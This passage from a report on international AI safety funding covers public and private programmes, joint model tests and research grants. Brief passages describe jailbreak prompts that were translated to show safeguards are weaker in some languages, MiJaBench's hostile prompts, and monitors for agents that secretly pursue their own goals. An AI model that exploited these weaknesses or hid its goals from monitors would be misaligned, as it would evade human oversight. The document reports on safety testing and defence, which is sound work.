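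China is another possible source of funding. Asia Times reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The article mentions no grants for safety research as part of these partnerships. A partnership that supplied Chinese models and trained engineers would mainly be general development, though local researchers would gain models to test. It would count as safety funding if it also paid those researchers to look for dangerous behaviour in the models and let them publish what they found.

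### Where export controls bind

American export controls on chips affect some countries in the Global South. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Egypt, Pakistan, Jordan and Mongolia, among others. They also need one for countries under an American arms embargo, such as Sudan. An Egyptian university that wants its own H100 server may have to wait for a licence or buy weaker chips.

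Researchers can avoid most of the problem with export controls by renting chips, since someone with $10,000 needs only a few and can use them in a data centre abroad. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have gone further by limiting chip exports to most countries, including India, Kenya and Argentina, though it exempted orders of up to about 1,700 H100s. Export controls may help explain why a university in Cairo has no computing cluster, but they don't explain the lack of salaries for researchers in cities such as Nairobi.

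### Aid cuts, grant rules and visas

Britain is reducing its aid budget from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income, according to *UK aid spending to 2029* (2026) by ICAI, the country's aid watchdog. ICAI found that annual allocations to Kenya, Tanzania, Rwanda and Malawi will each fall to £5 million by 2028-29, which must cover all of the country programme's work. Across all regions, the FCDO's bilateral budget will be 43 percent lower in 2028-29 than in 2024-25, according to Bond's *New FCDO annual report lays bare devastating cuts to the poorest* (2026).

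AI4D has not suffered in the same way so far, and its published budget runs to March 2029, but it may still come under pressure. The FCDO's technology directorate has £70 million for the next three years, according to ICTworks, a website about technology and development. If AI4D draws on that budget and spends evenly, it will use about 45 percent of the money. The FCDO also says it is moving from "grants to expertise", so researchers in countries such as Kenya may receive more British advice and less money for living costs.

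African laboratories have already lost American aid, for reasons unrelated to export controls. USAID had agreed to help pay for a new AI4D computing project before the Trump administration dismantled the agency. But aid agencies had mostly paid for AI in health and farming, so the cuts explain the loss of computers and training better than they explain the shortage of safety grants, which predates the cuts.

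The White House's proposed limit on direct awards to foreign organisations would make American public money harder for them to get. The limit is not in force, so it cannot have affected past funding. Even without it, the National Science Foundation rarely funded foreign organisations directly.

Visa rules are a bigger reason why researchers struggle to meet their mentors. AI Safety South Africa advertised Cape Town as an option for people facing restrictive visa rules, and its fellows came from eight countries, including China, India and Sudan. Security policy does play some part, since the American entry ban on Sudanese citizens is officially a national-security measure. However, the ban's stated reasons are terrorism and poor vetting of travellers, and it applies regardless of profession.

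Low government interest explains more of the shortage than any of these. The main science councils of Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund AI but have no identifiable budget for safety. India gives safety a tiny share of a large programme. Governments with urgent needs in health and education may reasonably expect American and Chinese developers to pay for making their own models safe, but those developers have less commercial reason to test a model in Guaraní than in English.

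### Who chooses the questions

Critics of Northern donors argue that a focus on human extinction draws attention and money away from people AI already harms. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* takes the criticism seriously but favours work on catastrophic risks. It also warns that local institutions may not want to look like branches of a foreign movement when American donors pay for nearly all the safety programmes.

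ILINA's research topics give some evidence of how much influence the donors have. In 2025 ILINA invited research on how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risks, those that could destroy humanity or its future. Its suggested topics for governance fellows in 2026 began with African AI policymaking and also included the effect of European AI law on poorer countries, risks specific to the Global South, and misuse in sectors such as healthcare. The change shows that a programme with these donors can widen its agenda. But the African policies ILINA wants to encourage must still be "aligned with AI safety objectives", and a researcher who thought those objectives mistaken would probably apply elsewhere.

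Public donors also set research agendas. AI4D counts health projects and asks grantees to build gender and disability into their plans. A Kenyan who wants to study whether AI models resist being switched off may find it easier to get money from Tallinn's fund than from the British and Canadian governments.

Some subjects suit both local and foreign priorities. Researchers at Brazil's Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench, a set of hostile prompts in English and Portuguese about different minority groups. They found that a model's refusal rate for harmful requests could change sharply depending on the group targeted. This matters to Brazilians whom the abuse would hurt, and to developers because it shows that their safeguards are unreliable. The university is public, so Brazilian taxpayers probably pay for part of this work even though no science council has a budget line for AI safety.

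### Where the researchers go

The Buenos Aires hub says it has helped at least five members into full-time safety jobs and 20 into outside fellowships and courses. It lists ten posts held by people connected with it, of which two are at Latin American institutions. One is a professorship at the University of Buenos Aires, and the other is the directorship of CEGIA, a Brazilian organisation. The other eight include jobs at American non-profits and a research post at Oxford. A researcher may work for an American organisation while living in Argentina, but most of the people listed answer to managers abroad.

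A country can still benefit from researchers who emigrate. A Colombian researcher at OpenAI gave the closing talk at the Bogotá event by video, and three of the event's mentors joined online from Europe. People who move abroad also earn more and gain experience they could not get at home. But younger researchers lose a supervisor they could have met every week.

The way donors structure grants makes researchers more likely to leave. Donors have paid for courses, scholarships and events in Buenos Aires, but Manifund reports that the terms of the local hub's grants do not allow it to pay salaries. The hub's directors have used their own money to hire a part-time operations manager and some community managers. The hub estimates that a senior full-time organiser would cost $3,000 a month.

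Donors have also let programmes end before they could provide lasting jobs. The AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM and Condor Camp, a Brazilian-founded training programme, have both closed. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a large donor to effective altruism, had already led to the cancellation of outreach across Latin America. A researcher who finishes a six-month scholarship in Buenos Aires can apply for permanent jobs in London or California but will find few at home.

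## International research networks and the public money behind them

The governments of Britain, Singapore and several other countries fund cross-border AI safety work, some of which includes scientists from China. Their spending is the best evidence that governments do not leave such work to philanthropy.

### Reports that include China

Governments requested the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Britain commissioned it and owns the copyright. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), names 14 secretariat staff, nine at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. If they all worked full time and cost £80,000 each, the secretariat alone would cost about £1.1 million a year.

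The public money pays for a review of existing research, with no new experiments or policy recommendations. China and other countries nominated experts to the advisory panel. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of the founders of IDAIS, served as senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy, was in the writing group. The nominees comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. A government can therefore take part without endorsing every sentence, which probably makes it easier for rivals to sit on the same panel.

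Chinese companies were less involved. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, reviewed the 2026 edition, and none is Chinese. A developer such as Zhipu may know things about its own models that a professor at Tsinghua does not.

The United States supported the first edition but, as Bengio confirmed, declined to back the 2026 edition. The work could continue because Britain was paying for it. American scientists stayed involved, and at least eight members of the writing group worked at American universities or think tanks.

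The UN General Assembly created its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The panel has 40 seats, with no more than two per nationality. Over 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. China and the United States have two members each, all serving in a personal capacity. The panel reviews research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, so its reports cover subjects such as farming and jobs as well as safety. Its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out in July after a three-day meeting and more than 60 virtual ones.

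The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gave the UN's scientific panel on AI no new budget. It told UN staff to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth, contributed, and the secretariat credits them with making the panel's work possible. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the panel's report gives neither the amounts nor any conditions. Without the amounts, outsiders can't tell how much of the work the Omidyar fund paid for.

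The UN's existing resources come largely from members' dues, and the United States and China together owe about 42 percent of those dues. American dues therefore nominally support a panel that Washington opposes. In February 2026 the United States forced a recorded vote on the panel's members and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. Its representative called the panel and the related UN dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She also warned against regulating technologies that would determine "economic and strategic competition". Her objections involved sovereignty, regulation and rivalry, and only the rivalry fits the claim that security framing keeps governments away.

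Other donors may not be reliable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes UN bodies competing for a shrinking pool of contributions. Many governments also want something other than safety from the UN. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) reports that the UN received over 1,500 written submissions before its first global dialogue on AI in July. In them, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This supports the explanation that officials have little interest in AI safety.

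The Singapore Consensus costs less than a standing panel because it needs only a short meeting and a drafting team. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore's government organises the Consensus but gets only a small share of the benefit from this public good. It also gains influence that it doesn't have to share, and it has an interest in staying on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. The Consensus sets research priorities but doesn't fund them, so a Tsinghua scientist who helps choose them still has to find money elsewhere.

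### Joint tests without a Chinese institute

In November 2024 ten governments' AI safety institutes and similar offices formed a network to improve the testing of advanced models. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

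The network has run three joint tests. The second, in early 2025, had one part on cybersecurity and another on whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the language part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The testers chose two models with published weights, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2. They translated prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 in all. Four groups of prompts requested help with violent crime, help with non-violent crime, private information and copyrighted material. The fifth contained "jailbreaks", which are designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable,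 and people who spoke the language checked its judgements.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the safeguards' strength varied with both the language and the type of harm, so a model that refused a request in English might not refuse it in Telugu. The AI judge's reliability also varied, which matters because many developers use such judges to save money. The testers also found that they needed culturally appropriate translations and clearer instructions for the human checkers.

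Public money for AI safety work is scarce in Africa, but a Kenyan government institute helped to test models in Kiswahili as part of the exercise. Institutes gain different experience depending on their role in a joint test, so *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) records who designed each test and who ran the models, as well as who took part. Only three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the evaluations in the cybersecurity half of the third test, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

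That third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used two models as agents and two others as judges in nine languages. Britain led the work on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the members cared more about finding faults in their testing methods than about the scores. The United States did not take part. By November 2026 the network had published no further joint test, although Singapore and South Korea had run their own on whether agents leak data during routine work.

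The network has since put more effort into guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 and finished its first best-practice document, which advises outside testers on choosing benchmarks, comparing results and drawing out what a model can do. The United States is still a member. Its institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego and intends to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026).

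Even America's allies depend on its companies for many of the most capable models. In June 2026 an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable two new models worldwide for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount. A foreign institute testing either model would have had to stop or switch to another, even if its government was a US ally.

China is building its own arrangements. In July 2026 CAICT, a state-linked think tank, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing models. The same month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tanner and colleagues. The organization's focus is broader than safety, but if its members later agree on joint tests, some countries may have to choose between two sets of methods or pay to take part in both.

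### The Alignment Project

Britain also pays for new research in other countries. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund work on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. By February 2026 the project had £27 million (about $36 million), roughly 11 times the documented private grants for dialogues with China.

Some of the money is private. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and two British research agencies as partners, alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and several private funders. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The announcement does not break down the rest, so the public share is unclear.

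More than 800 applications came from 42 countries. Sixty projects in eight countries won grants, averaging roughly £450,000. One grant went to LawZero, a Canadian non-profit that Bengio founded. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to pursue goals of its own as little as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people.

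Other grants went to American universities. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the economics of incentives to study what rules would constrain an AI system's behaviour, including what it should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Current procedures produce strong models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer results. Through these grants, a British-led fund is paying for safety research in the United States while the US government proposes to stop most direct federal awards to foreign organisations.

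Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board, which the UK Government promoted at the launch. The project's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest, and LawZero would be a strong candidate for almost any safety fund. Still, the public programmes depend heavily on Bengio, much as the private dialogues depend on a few donors. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, leads the author list of the Singapore Consensus and helped to found IDAIS.

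The Alignment Project's rules do not exclude Chinese applicants. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets no limit on nationality and allows applications from any university that can receive money from its own country's main research funder, which would include Tsinghua. Applicants must also pass checks on their finances, legal status and risk of fraud. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funding partner to score proposals by its own criteria. The British government described the partners as "like-minded" and said the work would provide "strong national security foundations". A Chinese applicant could meet every published condition and still find no partner willing to fund it.

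The terms also make it hard for small groups in poorer countries to apply. The project normally pays monthly in arrears, so the recipient must cover salaries first. It requires the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation, and it won't pay for training. Kenya's ILINA Program and the Buenos Aires hub mainly train people, and neither is likely to have months of salaries in reserve, so a foundation that pays in advance suits them better.

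Public support can also end quickly. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute promised to open a second round that summer. It now says on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A research group that missed the first round may need private money to keep its staff until one of those grants opens.

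### What companies and foundations add

Amazon, a partner in the Alignment Project, supplies computing time, and private investors may fund projects that could become businesses. The UK AI Security Institute, another partner, has over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. It assigns each shortlisted applicant an expert to help improve the proposal, which a separate panel then judges. A government's involvement also gives a university some assurance that a foreign grant is legitimate, which an unfamiliar donor could not offer.

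OpenAI's money creates a conflict of interest, because the project may fund researchers who find faults in OpenAI's own models. Having a public body run the selection reduces the risk that a company will steer money away from awkward questions. Some risk remains, because each partner can apply its own criteria and a government that wants the company to contribute again has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

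The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, runs the AI Safety Fund, and foundations contribute to it. The Forum says the 11 recipients in the fund's second group shared more than $5 million. One of them, the London research group Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect, without looking inside the model, whether an agent is secretly pursuing its own goals. Another, the California Institute of Technology, is using AI to detect dangerous proteins built to imitate known threats. Guest and Williams would probably keep a project like that out of discussions with China, because the knowledge needed to detect such a protein could help someone design one, a problem that private funders face as much as public ones do.

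Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, made its own safety grants before it joined the Alignment Project. In February 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 projects, including one led by Bengio in Canada. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, offered the recipients computing time, and OpenAI offered them access to its models. A foundation can arrange such a package without needing several governments to agree. But private donors may also see AI as a contest between states. Eric Schmidt chaired a US national security commission that urged the country to stay ahead of China in AI.

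Several of these sources can support the same organisation. FAR.AI received commitments of more than $30 million from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and a research centre at Georgetown University, among others. Adding up the totals announced by all these funders and recipients would therefore count some of the money twice. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the organisation plans to use part of the money for workshops in Asia and the Global South, and to work with AI safety institutes on ways to verify developers' claims, an example of how private money can pay for expertise that governments use later.

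### Where the money stops

| Programme | Who pays | Who can take part | What it produces | Researchers based in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Mainly Britain | National nominees and invited experts | Review of research | Yes, as advisers and a writer |
| UN scientific panel | UN budget, Germany, Japan, Spain, Omidyar Network Fund | 40 members chosen from an open call | Review of research | Yes, two members from China |
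| Singapore Consensus | Singapore | Invited experts | Research priorities | Yes, including on the steering committee |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Member governments | Ten members | Joint tests and guidance | No Chinese member |
| Alignment Project | Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, companies, private funders | Institutions in any country, after checks | New research | Eligible on paper, no confirmed award |
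| AI Safety Fund | AI developers and foundations | Researchers who answer its calls | New research | No confirmed award |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 grants | One foundation | Researchers in several countries | New research | No confirmed award |

China takes part in the three programmes that produce reports or priorities. None of the four that pay for tests or new research has a confirmed Chinese partner, and two of them, the AI Safety Fund and Schmidt Sciences, use private money. If conditions on government grants were the only obstacle, these two funders could have paid for joint experiments with Chinese laboratories. They may have received no good proposals, or may share governments' worries about helping a rival.

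Singapore is the clearest exception. In late 2024 its government ran a challenge in "red teaming", which means trying to make AI models misbehave. Participants from nine Asian countries, including China, looked for cultural bias in models from several developers. The Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* describes a later round with 14 Asia-Pacific countries, which found that AI applications protected private data less well in some languages. Public money can therefore pay for practical testing with Chinese participants. But participants in the first challenge tested other developers' models, which is less sensitive than Chinese and Western laboratories opening their own systems to each other.

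Some joint experiments may also have public support that doesn't appear in any list of grants. Tsinghua and Cambridge both receive public money, so Chinese and British taxpayers probably helped fund their joint study of loss of control by paying for salaries and buildings. Small projects that need little computing can run on this kind of support, but a large one would need its own grant.

Public money moves easily between countries that are not rivals, but the United States has been less willing than the others. It stayed out of the third joint test, withdrew its backing from the International AI Safety Report and voted against the UN panel's members. Britain, by contrast, renamed its institute in February 2025 and launched the Alignment Project five months later. Treating AI as a security matter seems to have helped the institute attract money for work with allies.

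The network could include China in a joint experiment at little risk by asking a Chinese institute to run the Mandarin prompts on models with published weights. The network could then compare the answers with its own. Nobody would need to share a confidential model, and the partners could publish everything. CAICT, which already tests models, would be an obvious candidate. The experiment would cost a few salaries and some computing time, which any member could afford, but the ten members would have to agree to invite a Chinese institute.
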